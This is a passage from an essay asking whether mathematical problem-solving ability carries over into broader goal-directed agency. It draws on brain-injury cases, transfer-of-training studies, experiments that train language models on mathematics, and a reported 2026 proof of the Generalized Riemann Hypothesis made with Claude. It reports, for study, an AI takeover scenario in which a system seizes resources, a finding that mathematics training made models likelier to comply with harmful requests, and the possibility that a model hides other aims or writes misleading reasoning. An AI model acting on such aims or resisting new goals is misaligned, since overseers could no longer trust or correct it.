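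### What kind of problem is research mathematics?

York University's *The Differential Roles of the Prefrontal Cortex in Real-World Problem Solving*, a page on Goel's research, argues that laboratory tasks are well structured, while real-world problems have both well-structured and ill-structured parts. The two kinds of task can look similar. In an experiment in *Creative brains*, healthy people arranged the same tables and chairs in a plan of a conference room under two sets of instructions. The first required the two tables to face each other and the long one to be parallel to the screen, while the second required the room to be spacious and encourage collaboration. The second version is ill structured because people have to decide for themselves what makes a room good for collaboration, whereas anyone can check whether two tables face each other.

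Research mathematics is a mixture too, though an unusual one, because its ill-structured parts come with a very strict test.

| Task | Goal | Permitted steps | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Given | A few listed moves | Exact |
| Proving a stated theorem | Given | Any valid step, including new definitions | Exact, though checking may take months |
| Deciding what to prove | The mathematician chooses | Examples, reading, guesses, conversations | Partly a matter of judgement |
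| Designing a laboratory | The client gives part of it | Almost anything that people can build | Largely a matter of judgement |

A mathematician with EVR's injury might therefore still prove a lemma that a colleague gave her, but be unable to settle on a conjecture, much as EVR couldn't settle on a restaurant. With injuries like those of Shallice and Burgess's patients, she might forget to go back to a half-finished argument after a week of teaching. With the architect's injury, she might understand a conjecture perfectly but produce three unconnected beginnings of a proof. These are guesses, since there seems to be no published study of a research mathematician's work after such an injury.

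The nearest cases address different questions. University of Basel's *Struck by genius* describes JP, a man who sees complex geometrical images when he looks at certain formulas. Seeing these images may help a mathematician, but it isn't the same as proving anything. CORDIS's *How the damaged brain reorganises to restore mathematical function* describes a European project that followed mathematical abilities in people with brain tumours before and after surgery. The project studied how the brain handles numbers and calculation, not the long search for a proof.

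A proper test would compare an injured mathematician with a healthy one in three situations. In the first, a colleague would give each of them a theorem to prove and check on their progress every hour. In the second, they would get a theorem but no reminders. In the third, they would have a month to find something worth proving. If the injured mathematician did well only with the colleague's help, her ability to find proofs would have survived the loss of control over her own work. If she failed even with that help, finding proofs would seem to require some of the abilities the injury had destroyed.

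### Fifteen mathematicians in a scanner

Scans of healthy mathematicians offer another way to look for separate brain systems. *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) compared 15 professional mathematicians with 15 other people of equal academic standing. In the scanner, participants listened to short statements and had four seconds after each one to decide whether it was true, false or meaningless.

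The mathematical statements came from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. One was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", which means that if a certain way of measuring size is unaffected by shifts from the left, it is also unaffected by shifts from the right. The other statements were about nature and history, such as whether ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts. The mathematicians scored 63% on the mathematical statements and 65% on the others. The other group scored 64% on nature and history but only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%.

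In the mathematicians, all four branches of mathematics activated the same set of areas on both sides of the brain, towards the front, near the top and low down at the sides. Hardly any of these areas overlapped with those for understanding sentences, but they did overlap with those that both groups used for simple arithmetic and recognising numbers.

Injuries also suggest that mathematics is separate from language. Scientific American's *Math without Words* describes three middle-aged men who had impressive mathematical abilities despite severe damage to the language centres of the brain. Together, the scans and injuries are good evidence that people can do some mathematics without much help from language. There seems to be no similar combination of scan and injury evidence that mathematics is separate from everyday planning.

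The scans showed more activity in part of the lower middle frontal lobes, roughly where EVR was injured, when people thought about nature and history than when they thought about mathematics. That fits the idea that someone with his injury could still judge mathematical statements. But deciding whether a statement about ancient Greece is true doesn't involve planning a life, and four seconds is too short for the kind of search that produces a proof.

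Researchers make such maps by subtracting activity in one condition from activity in the other, which also removes whatever the two tasks share. If keeping the instructions in mind and wanting to answer correctly raise the activity of some area by 10 units, whichever kind of statement the person hears, the 10 units cancel out and the area doesn't appear on the map. It could still be essential to both tasks. A separate network for mathematics is therefore no evidence that mathematicians work without goals.

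Some of the results suggest a link with goals. The mathematical areas overlap with the "multiple demand system", a set of areas active in many tasks that require effort and control. Amalric and Dehaene showed that difficulty alone doesn't explain their findings, since easy mathematics activated the areas more than hard questions about nature and history did. But the areas could still be involved in control. The caudate nucleus, which plays a part in motivation and attention, responded to mathematics only in the mathematicians and to non-mathematical statements only in the other group, perhaps because each group cared more about its own subject.

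Longer tasks might reveal more frontal activity. *Math on cortex*, which reports on experts following long mathematical demonstrations, suggests that short tasks with simple numbers may miss frontal activity that occurs during advanced mathematics. But following a demonstration is different from finding one, so a scan of someone stuck on a problem for an afternoon would be more useful.

### Losing mathematics and keeping a life

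Completing a double dissociation would require someone who has lost the ability to solve mathematical problems but still manages her life. Some people lose arithmetic after a brain injury. Discover's *A Head for Numbers* describes Monsieur N., who could tell which of two numbers was bigger but could not add or multiply them. His case shows that calculation has several parts that can fail separately, and *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* reports that estimating and exact calculation activate partly different areas in healthy people. Someone who can't multiply may still follow a geometrical argument.

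Other people have difficulty with numbers from childhood, a condition called dyscalculia. Many of them hold down jobs and bring up families, though weak numeracy does have disadvantages. *The brain-structural correlates of mathematical expertise* cites research suggesting that numeracy contributes even more than literacy to employment, education and wellbeing. That doesn't show that numeracy and everyday planning rely on the same mental processes, because employers ask for qualifications in mathematics and anyone with a mortgage has to deal with numbers.

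These people show that managing everyday life doesn't require much mathematics, which nobody in the 2021 dispute denied. Yudkowsky argued that very strong problem solving comes with consequentialist cognition, and a well-organised parent who can't do fractions isn't a counterexample. She may also be an excellent problem solver, since getting three children to different schools with one car involves subgoals, dead ends and a deadline, even if it involves no algebra.

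So these cases don't establish a double dissociation. EVR lost the ability to organise his life but kept what intelligence tests measure. Monsieur N. lost only arithmetic, which is a small part of what those tests measure and an even smaller part of mathematical research. The cases therefore don't rule out the simplest explanation of EVR's condition, which is that running a life is harder than answering test questions.

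### Skills learned before the injury

An injured adult who still proved theorems would show that the skill can outlast broader agency, but not that anyone could acquire it without broader agency. The same limit applies to EVR, who became an accountant before his operation, and to the architect, who learned to design with an undamaged brain. Both had spent years choosing courses, meeting deadlines and wanting to do well.

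Researchers have better evidence about vision than about agency. In *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) scanned blind mathematicians and found the same mathematical network as in sighted ones. Sight helps most people learn geometry, but the network can evidently develop without it. The equivalent evidence for agency would be someone who learned advanced mathematics without ever developing lasting aims or the ability to pursue them.

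People who injure their frontal lobes in infancy come closest to growing up without everyday agency. One woman was run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old, and researchers studied her when she was 20. The few such people in the literature had serious behavioural problems as adults, and none seems to have become a mathematician. But a student who can't keep appointments or finish coursework is unlikely to get through a mathematics degree, even if she is good at proofs. Ngo objects that problem-solving ability and broader agency occur together in humans because of a particular history. This applies to education as well, because universities select for both. The lack of mathematicians without broader agency may therefore be due more to how people train mathematicians than to what mathematics requires.

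## Does skill in mathematics spread to the rest of life?

Researchers can look for a link between problem solving and everyday agency by studying brain injuries, or by training one ability and seeing whether the other improves. Yudkowsky's forecast depends on such a link, because he expected a system that became very good at one subject to pick up others.

### From handaxes to theorems

Yudkowsky didn't set out his evolutionary argument in numbered steps, but it seems to run as follows:

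1. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as making tools, hunting and dealing with other people.
2. People can use these brains to do advanced mathematics.
3. So the ancestral tasks and mathematics have deep patterns of problem solving in common.
4. A system that becomes very good at mathematics is therefore likely to learn those patterns.
5. So it might also acquire the other skills, including the skill of manipulating people.

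Step 4 reverses the direction of transfer, which had run from survival skills to mathematics. If surviving on the savannah takes ten patterns and mathematics takes only three of them, someone with all ten can learn mathematics, but a system trained only on mathematics would still lack the other seven. The argument works in both directions only if the two sets of patterns are nearly the same, as they are for driving red cars and blue cars.

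Yudkowsky argued for a large overlap by pointing out that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they can design cars. He had once used this argument against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many subjects, and he thought GPT-3 was even more general than he had claimed at the time. But GPT-3 learned from text about almost everything, so its breadth doesn't show that training in one narrow subject would produce similar breadth.

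### The genomic bottleneck

Ngo replied that people are general learners because genes carry very little of what parents know, a limit that doesn't apply to AI. If genes carried more, he argued, individual people would be much worse at tasks nobody had faced before.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already estimated this limit, which he called the genomic bottleneck, in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections between them. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37), so a full list of connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, which at two bits each can hold 6 × 10⁹ bits, less than a gigabyte. The list would be about 600,000 times too long, so the genome can hold only rules for wiring up a brain.

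Zador thinks that rules short enough to pass through the bottleneck may be more generic, and so more likely to work for new tasks. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for example, have quite similar wiring. This supports Ngo, but Zador puts much more weight on innate behaviour than Ngo does. He argues that animal brains are not blank slates, and that selection favours animals that learn only what they need to survive. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Humans have an unusually long childhood in which to learn, but they are born with a good deal built in.

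AIs don't go through anything like this bottleneck. Zador notes that when developers train an existing network on a new task, they usually start with all or most of its connections. A network that can keep so much has less need for a compact general method. Yudkowsky partly agreed and called the bottleneck a valid reason why humans generalise.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) restate the puzzle in terms of artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Researchers could therefore test Ngo's point directly by training two networks on the same mathematics, passing only one through a bottleneck, and seeing which then learns an unrelated subject faster.

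### Old circuits and bodily metaphors

Reading and arithmetic are too recent for evolution to have produced brain areas for them, so the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposes that people learn them by recycling circuits that evolved for something similar. Infants and monkeys can tell a larger collection from a much smaller one, and arithmetic seems to build on the brain areas that let them do this. In 2009 Dehaene and his colleagues trained a program to tell from brain scans whether people were moving their eyes left or right. Without further training, the program could also distinguish subtraction from addition better than chance, apparently because people doing arithmetic move along a mental number line.

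If Dehaene is right, step 3 may be too strong. People could have learned arithmetic because a circuit for space happened to suit it, not because hunting and arithmetic share a deep way of solving problems. Learning a new skill with an old circuit also doesn't necessarily improve what the circuit did before, and may weaken it. In a 2010 study by Dehaene and colleagues, an area that responds to written words responded somewhat less to faces in people who had learned to read.

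The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people understand mathematics through metaphors drawn from bodily experience. For example, people may think of addition as combining piles of objects or taking steps along a path, and of a set as a container. Mathematicians who reviewed the book objected that a metaphor is not a definition. The same person may picture one term in several ways, and a proof is valid whichever picture she uses. Lakoff and Núñez also relied mostly on analysing mathematical ideas and language, which is weak evidence of how mathematicians think.

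Both accounts explain how ordinary abilities could help someone learn mathematics, but neither gives much reason to expect that proving theorems would make a person better at walking along paths or packing containers.

### Training one skill and testing another

People have long believed that mathematics improves the mind in general. Plato thought that training in arithmetic made even slow people quicker, and John Locke wanted people to study mathematics to make them "reasonable creatures". Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a simple version of the idea in 1901. They had people practise tasks such as estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. The improvement carried over only partly and unevenly, even between tasks that looked much alike. They concluded that practice in one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

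In a 1924 study of school subjects, Thorndike found that a year of French, chemistry or trigonometry was associated with a small improvement on an intelligence test, while the improvement for arithmetic, geometry and algebra was barely above zero.

Psychologists now distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) or at Chinese (far). They summarise an analysis that pooled 14 meta-analyses of programmes such as memory exercises, music lessons, chess and video games, with 21,968 participants in all. The table gives some of the far transfer results in standard deviations. The last column includes only studies in which the comparison group also did some activity, and corrects for the tendency of journals to publish positive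 results.

| Training | All studies | Active comparison group, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Memory exercises, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Overall | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Even the uncorrected effect is small, and would put the typical trained person ahead of about 55% of untrained people. The chess result in the last column rests on only three samples, but the pattern is the same for every kind of training, and Gobet and Sala found no sign of differences between them beyond chance. Training did improve performance on tasks similar to the ones people practiced, which is called near transfer.

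A count of published reviews looks a little better for far transfer. *Training Willpower* lists 16 meta-analyses of cognitive training, of which ten found significant near transfer and four found significant far transfer. It defines far transfer loosely, though, and includes cases where memory training improves another basic mental skill, such as holding back a response.

The results of these programmes are evidence against the idea that any kind of mental exercise strengthens a general ability. But most of the programmes are much shorter and easier than a mathematics degree, so years of proving theorems might still strengthen one.

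### A year of school mathematics

In *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, Attridge and Inglis (2013) followed students in England, aged about 16, through the first year of A-levels, the two-year courses that pupils take before university. Of those who took reasoning tests at both the start and the end of the year, 44 were studying mathematics and 38 were studying English literature but not mathematics.

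The main test had 32 questions about rules such as "if there is a T on the card, then there is a 7". The students had to say whether a conclusion followed. The table shows how the mathematics students' willingness to accept each kind of conclusion changed over the year, in standard deviations.

| What the student is told | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a T | There is a 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
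| There is no T | There is no 7 | No | −0.61 |
| There is a 7 | There is a T | No | −0.47 |
| There is no 7 | There is no T | Yes | −0.45 |

The literature students didn't change significantly on any of the four. The mathematics students got better at rejecting bad inferences, but they also became more likely to reject the good one in the last row. They seem to have started treating "if T, then 7" as irrelevant unless the card had a T.

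Nobody had taught the students this. Attridge and Inglis checked 929 questions from recent examinations and found only one with an explicit "if … then" sentence. They suggest that the students learned it by solving equations, where they assume one thing and work out what follows. Working back from a false result to a false assumption becomes routine only later, with proofs by contradiction.

The students had chosen their own subjects, and those who chose mathematics started with higher scores on a test of general reasoning (9.6 out of 18, compared with 6.9). After Attridge and Inglis adjusted for this, the two groups still differed in how their reasoning about "if" had changed. But both groups improved only slightly on the general test, and the mathematics students did not improve significantly more. Studying mathematics had apparently changed how they handled "if" without making them better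 reasoners overall.

*Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* reports similar results from later work. Studies of students in England and Cyprus have mostly found that studying mathematics is associated with rejecting the two bad inferences, and a second study confirmed that English students became less willing to accept the good one in the last row. Abstract rules about cards are also quite close to mathematics, so a student who has learned to reason correctly about them might still reason badly about whether to lend her brother money.

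### Skills, aims and room to improve

None of these studies was designed to find out whether mathematics changes what people want. In Yudkowsky's formula, Σ *P(r | x) s(r)*, better reasoning could help a person think of more options *x* or predict their results *r* more accurately without changing the scores *s(r)*, which represent the person's aims. Attridge and Inglis did include a questionnaire on how much people enjoy hard thinking, and found no difference between the groups and no change over the year. That is some evidence about motives, but enjoying hard thinking is very different from wanting to change the world.

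Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars was about skill, not aims. He thinks the spread of skill is dangerous even if aims don't spread with it, because it makes the system much better at achieving any bad aim it acquires.

Far transfer is weak in people, which is evidence against skills spreading easily. But people who start a mathematics course already have general abilities, and the course may add little to them. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours and has spent many of them persuading people, finding lost things and planning her day. A year of mathematics lessons, at five hours a week for 35 weeks, adds 175 hours. If all this experience trains the same general ability, the lessons would hardly affect it, even if mathematics trained it as well as anything else does.

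Gobet and Sala's results for children weaken this reply a little, because children have more left to learn. But even a seven-year-old has had years of practice at getting what she wants, so the ideal test would be on a mind that had learned only mathematics.

### Training language models on mathematics

Language models first learn to predict text on nearly every subject, which produces a base model. Researchers can then train the base model on mathematics alone and compare the model before and after that training, which they can't do with a student.

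Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 existing models and found that, for most of those that were good at mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. They then trained one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the answer was right. In imitation training, it learned to reproduce a stronger model's correct solutions.

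| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Written planning problems | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognising invented claims | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every other skill tested, though by very different amounts. On four non-mathematical reasoning tests, the model's average score rose from 30.2 to about 51. The published average of 60.0 is a mistake, since it doesn't match the individual scores. Training by imitation improved mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but it damaged several other skills. So two models can reach a similar level in mathematics with very different effects on their other skills.

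Some of the gains may come from learning how to take a test. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained a smaller Qwen base model on mathematics, and its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 7% to 35%. These questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A base model that scores 7% is probably not giving its answers in the expected form, and training on mathematics would teach it to do so.

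The starting model also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Huan and colleagues' problems to Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In an idealised version of their theory, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that training favours, in the same proportions relative to each other, and drops the rest. Suppose a model would use strategy A on a new kind of problem 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training on mathematics favours A and B. After training, it uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. The model therefore improves on the new problem if only A works, but fails every time if only C works.

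This is a more exact form of Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of common elements. It also defines the evolutionary argument's "deep patterns" as strategies that work both in mathematics and in the rest of life. Training in mathematics should then help with tasks that need the same strategies and may hurt performance on tasks that don't.

Results on more distant subjects fit this. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small DeepSeek model on 40,000 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points on mathematics and fell by 1.8 points on average elsewhere. It got better at programming and worse at a group of tests that included law, medicine and finance. A Meta model trained in the same way gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

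DeepSeek's model had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, while Huan and colleagues started with a base model. That may explain much of the difference. A model that already reasons well may have little general skill left to gain from mathematics, and the same may be true of a sixteen-year-old.

### From other tasks to mathematics

Human history shows that skill at other tasks can transfer to mathematics, and the same transfer occurs in language models. Hu and colleagues found that training on subjects such as law and medicine improved mathematics, but training on mathematics didn't improve those subjects. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen base model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever of four subjects it trained on. Training on other subjects hardly changed its logic and puzzle skills.

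Two other experiments used tasks closer to those human ancestors faced. In *MARO* (2026), training in social games raised mathematics scores by roughly 2.5 to 3.3 points. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model trained only on household tasks in a text-based game had the highest average mathematics score of the versions tested. But *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that training on questions about what other people believe made no difference to mathematics performance.

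One would expect these asymmetries if mathematics needs only some of the patterns that other tasks need. But they could also arise because base models have already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and almost any further training may teach them to use it.

Mathematics helps less reliably with acting over many steps, the skill most relevant to broader agency. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *M2A* that adding mathematics to an agent's training barely helps it to act. They also took the changes that had made another model good at mathematical reasoning and added them to an agent. The combined model thought for longer but acted much less often. When they removed the part of those changes that interfered with switching between thought and action, the agent fixed 51.2% of a set of real software problems, up from 44.0%. This gives Yudkowsky some support, because mathematical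 reasoning could evidently help a system that already knew how to act, but it didn't teach a system to act.

### Did training change what the models pursued?

The tests in these experiments measure whether a model does well on tasks that someone has set, not what it would pursue if it had a choice. According to *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), it is unclear what behaviours, including unintended ones, this kind of reward training brings out. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training on mathematics made models somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests, but a model that complies too readily is pursuing someone else's goal.

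The models in the controlled experiments were also small. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a system trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were at the level of a "village idiot", and that he worried more about one at Einstein's level. The failure of small models to transfer their skills to law or medicine is therefore weak evidence against his forecast.

Researchers could test directly whether training in mathematics affects a model's aims by adapting Christiano's question about whether a system will accept a different target. Before and after the training, they would give the model a long task outside mathematics, change the goal halfway through, and record how often it keeps working towards the old one. If the model switched just as readily after training while its scores on other subjects rose, its skill would have spread without making it more resistant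 to new goals. If it switched less readily, the training would have changed more than its ability to solve problems.

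## Do reasoning models solve problems as people do?

Test scores measure how well a model does after training, but not how it works on a problem. How a reasoning model works is easier to study because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Researchers can analyse this text much as Schoenfeld analysed transcripts of students thinking aloud, and in 2025 one group applied his categories to it.

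### Schoenfeld's episodes in machine reasoning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, began with one model, DeepSeek-R1. They gave it questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and hand-labelled 3,087 sentences from 38 of its responses. They classed each sentence as one of Schoenfeld's six kinds of episode, from reading to verification, or as a seventh kind, monitoring, for remarks such as "But wait, hold on." Planning often led to implementation, and exploration often led back to analysis.

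Li and colleagues see a strong match between R1's behaviour and human behaviour, but they compared R1 with Schoenfeld's theory, not with people answering the same questions. They also had to give every sentence one of seven labels from research on people, so the result was bound to look somewhat human. SAT questions are also fairly routine, whereas Schoenfeld chose problems his students didn't know how to solve.

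The group's second paper, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), covered 15 models and 100 problems from a harder collection. The models wrote 410,991 sentences, too many to label by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 7,067 sentences, so the researchers used it to label the rest. In reasoning models, analysis and exploration were most common early, implementation peaked in the middle, and verification increased towards the end.

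Two of the models have versions that answer with a long chain of reasoning and versions that answer without one. The table shows how each version divided its text. Length is in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| | Phi-4 | Phi-4-Reasoning | Qwen-3-32B | Qwen-3-32B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 15.7% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Exploration | 0.2% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 11.6% |
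| Implementation | 64.1% | 37.5% | 65.8% | 36.9% |
| Verification | 4.3% | 8.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| Monitoring | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Average length | 1,316 | 9,957 | 2,649 | 12,931 |

Without the long chain, both models used most of their text to carry out an approach and hardly any to look for another, rather like Schoenfeld's students. After exploring, the models more often turned to monitoring or fresh analysis in correct solutions, and more often went on calculating or stopped in incorrect ones. The mathematician Schoenfeld studied differed from the students in much the same way. However, a hard problem could cause both poor monitoring and a wrong answer.

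There is reason not to read too much into these percentages. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a very small model that learned to reason by imitating R1, yet 13% of its text was exploration and 11% was verification, close to R1's 9% and 10%. A model can evidently copy the outward form of control from another model, and R1 may have learned some of that form from text that people wrote.

### Models and people side by side

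*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared a large collection of model reasoning with a few dozen human think-aloud records. People relied more on abstraction and on the concepts behind a problem, while models more often listed possibilities. On ill-structured problems, models tended to fall back on a rigid sequence of steps, although varied approaches and monitoring were associated with success.

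De Varda and colleagues, in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared how much effort people and reasoning models put into several kinds of problem, not the methods they used. Models wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that took people longer, and they wrote the most on the kinds of problem that people found most demanding.

The similarity is striking because nobody had trained the models to match human solving times. But people and models could find the same problems hard for different reasons. For example, multiplying on paper and adding on an abacus both take longer when the numbers have more digits, though the procedures differ.

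### Carrying on after finding the answer

Models also differ from people in when they stop. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, studied this by making models answer before they had finished reasoning. They interrupted one model, Nemotron, each time it was about to write "Wait" while solving problems from a mathematics contest. They then calculated its confidence from the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on that it gave to the tokens in its answer:

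*c* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

For example, if an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.6. Answers with higher confidence were more often right and were more likely to match the answer the model eventually gave, though the confidence isn't the chance that an answer is right.

After its confidence first reached 0.95, Nemotron typically wrote another 1,766 tokens, which is probably more than a thousand words. To see whether this helped, Hosseini and colleagues scored each continuation as 1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse and 0 if it did neither. At high confidence, the average score was close to zero. Unlike Schoenfeld's students, who stuck to approaches that weren't working, the model kept checking mostly settled answers for mistakes.

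The researchers then trained four models to predict their own confidence at various points in their reasoning. Although they never rewarded a model for writing less, the models' reasoning became 10% to 19% shorter on average, with little change in accuracy. The reduction extended from mathematics to science and programming. When the researchers shuffled the confidence scores before training, the reductions were smaller or disappeared. Better self-knowledge therefore seems to improve control in models, as it does in people, even without a new aim.

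### What the written reasoning leaves out

In one respect, a model's chain of reasoning is better evidence than a person's think-aloud protocol. A person who stops talking can go on solving the problem, but a model uses the text it has already written to produce each new token, so the text is part of the process.

A model's written reasoning shows only part of its process, because it leaves out the many calculations that produce each token. People's reports of their own thinking have a similar gap, since someone who knows that 3 + 4 is 7 has no steps to report. A model might likewise identify a lemma that will work before it writes out reasons for choosing it.

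A model's wording can also mislead. Nemotron sometimes wrote "Wait", which suggests doubt, when it was already assigning its answer a probability close to 1. Models learn such phrases from people, who mostly use them when they are unsure. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers does not specifically train it to describe its reasoning accurately.

Duncker thought that what a protocol did contain was fairly reliable. For models, even that is doubtful, because a sentence announcing a subgoal may be an imitation of how people write. But researchers can delete a lemma from a model's reasoning, which they can't do with a person, and see whether the model still reaches the answer when it continues from there. If it does, the lemma probably contributed little.

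### A guess about the Riemann hypothesis

Another way to compare models with people is to look at what they can do without broader agency. In a 2022 online discussion of the Ngo–Yudkowsky dialogue, Ngo listed tasks ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and asked which of them would lead people searching for a capable system to build a dangerous agent. He was willing to grant that taking over the galaxy would, but guessed that solving the Riemann hypothesis would not. Another participant suggested that a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis because the problem, though very hard, is isolated from the real world.

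The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single line. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and people who worry about AI had already used it as an example. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI that is asked to solve the problem and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so.

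On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four computer checks, which had all finished without errors by the next day.

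People will take longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to it, but the guide reduces the main inequality to 13 statements that it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical terms.

### Who did what

Alpöge chose the problem. He had secretly planned since his student days to work on it decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. Wiles similarly kept Fermat's problem in mind from the age of ten.

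He also supplied the direction, starting from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related result in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In outline, Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for five of them, there can be at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

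Alpöge had a simpler "toy" problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided the search towards a similar situation for the whole numbers. He and Claude looked at linking many constructions called theta lifts into a chain, with each one partly serving the purpose of a repeated zero. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, or a thousand links when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that there were dozens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. By his own account, he knew little about some of the mathematics it was using.

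He also decided when to announce the proof, asked the company whether he could, and took on the job of understanding it and explaining it to others.

Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude had less mathematical guidance. By August 2026, an employee who wasn't a mathematician had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each work on part of a task. They tested ideas against known zeros and refereed one another's work.

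They raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, which nobody had asked for, but they didn't prove the hypothesis. Claude then had subagents look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and prove it again from scratch. It also offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

This is plenty of evidence for subgoals and control. Claude dropped hundreds of ideas, changed how it organised the search and recognised a valuable result it hadn't been looking for. This evidence is also stronger than remarks in a chain of reasoning, because the results depended on this work and other people could check them. √*X* also doesn't look like something a solver finds by listing possibilities, so the models of 2025 may be a poor guide to those of late 2026.

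### What the proof doesn't settle

Ngo's guess has held up in the sense that an AI helped to solve the problem and no catastrophe followed. Claude didn't need the resources of the solar system, as in Bostrom's example. But the other participant's reason for the guess fits less well, because Claude wasn't isolated from the real world, even though the problem was. In the August attempt, it ran thousands of commands on a computer, downloaded papers and managed a team of copies of itself. It is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about people.

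Yudkowsky's 2021 concession was about a different kind of system, a shallow one that would learn patterns of proof by playing against itself. The 2026 proof doesn't show whether such a system could have produced it. The proof does fit his forecast that the first very powerful systems would be general by default, although Claude's breadth came from training on text about nearly everything, not from learning mathematics.

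Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. Williams quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. The comparison is about how powerful the system is, since enriched uranium is dangerous because of what people could do with it. Williams also considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

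Neither view reveals much about Claude's aims, and the proof can't either. A model with no aims beyond the theorem could have written those 17 million lines. So could a model that had other aims and did good work because its training rewarded it, or because good work would help with those aims later. Lean checks whether each step follows from the ones before it, and that doesn't depend on why the model wrote the step.

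Learning about the model's aims would require observing it when the task conflicts with some other outcome. A mathematician working alone on a proof rarely faces such a conflict, and apparently Claude didn't face one here.

### "Keep going"

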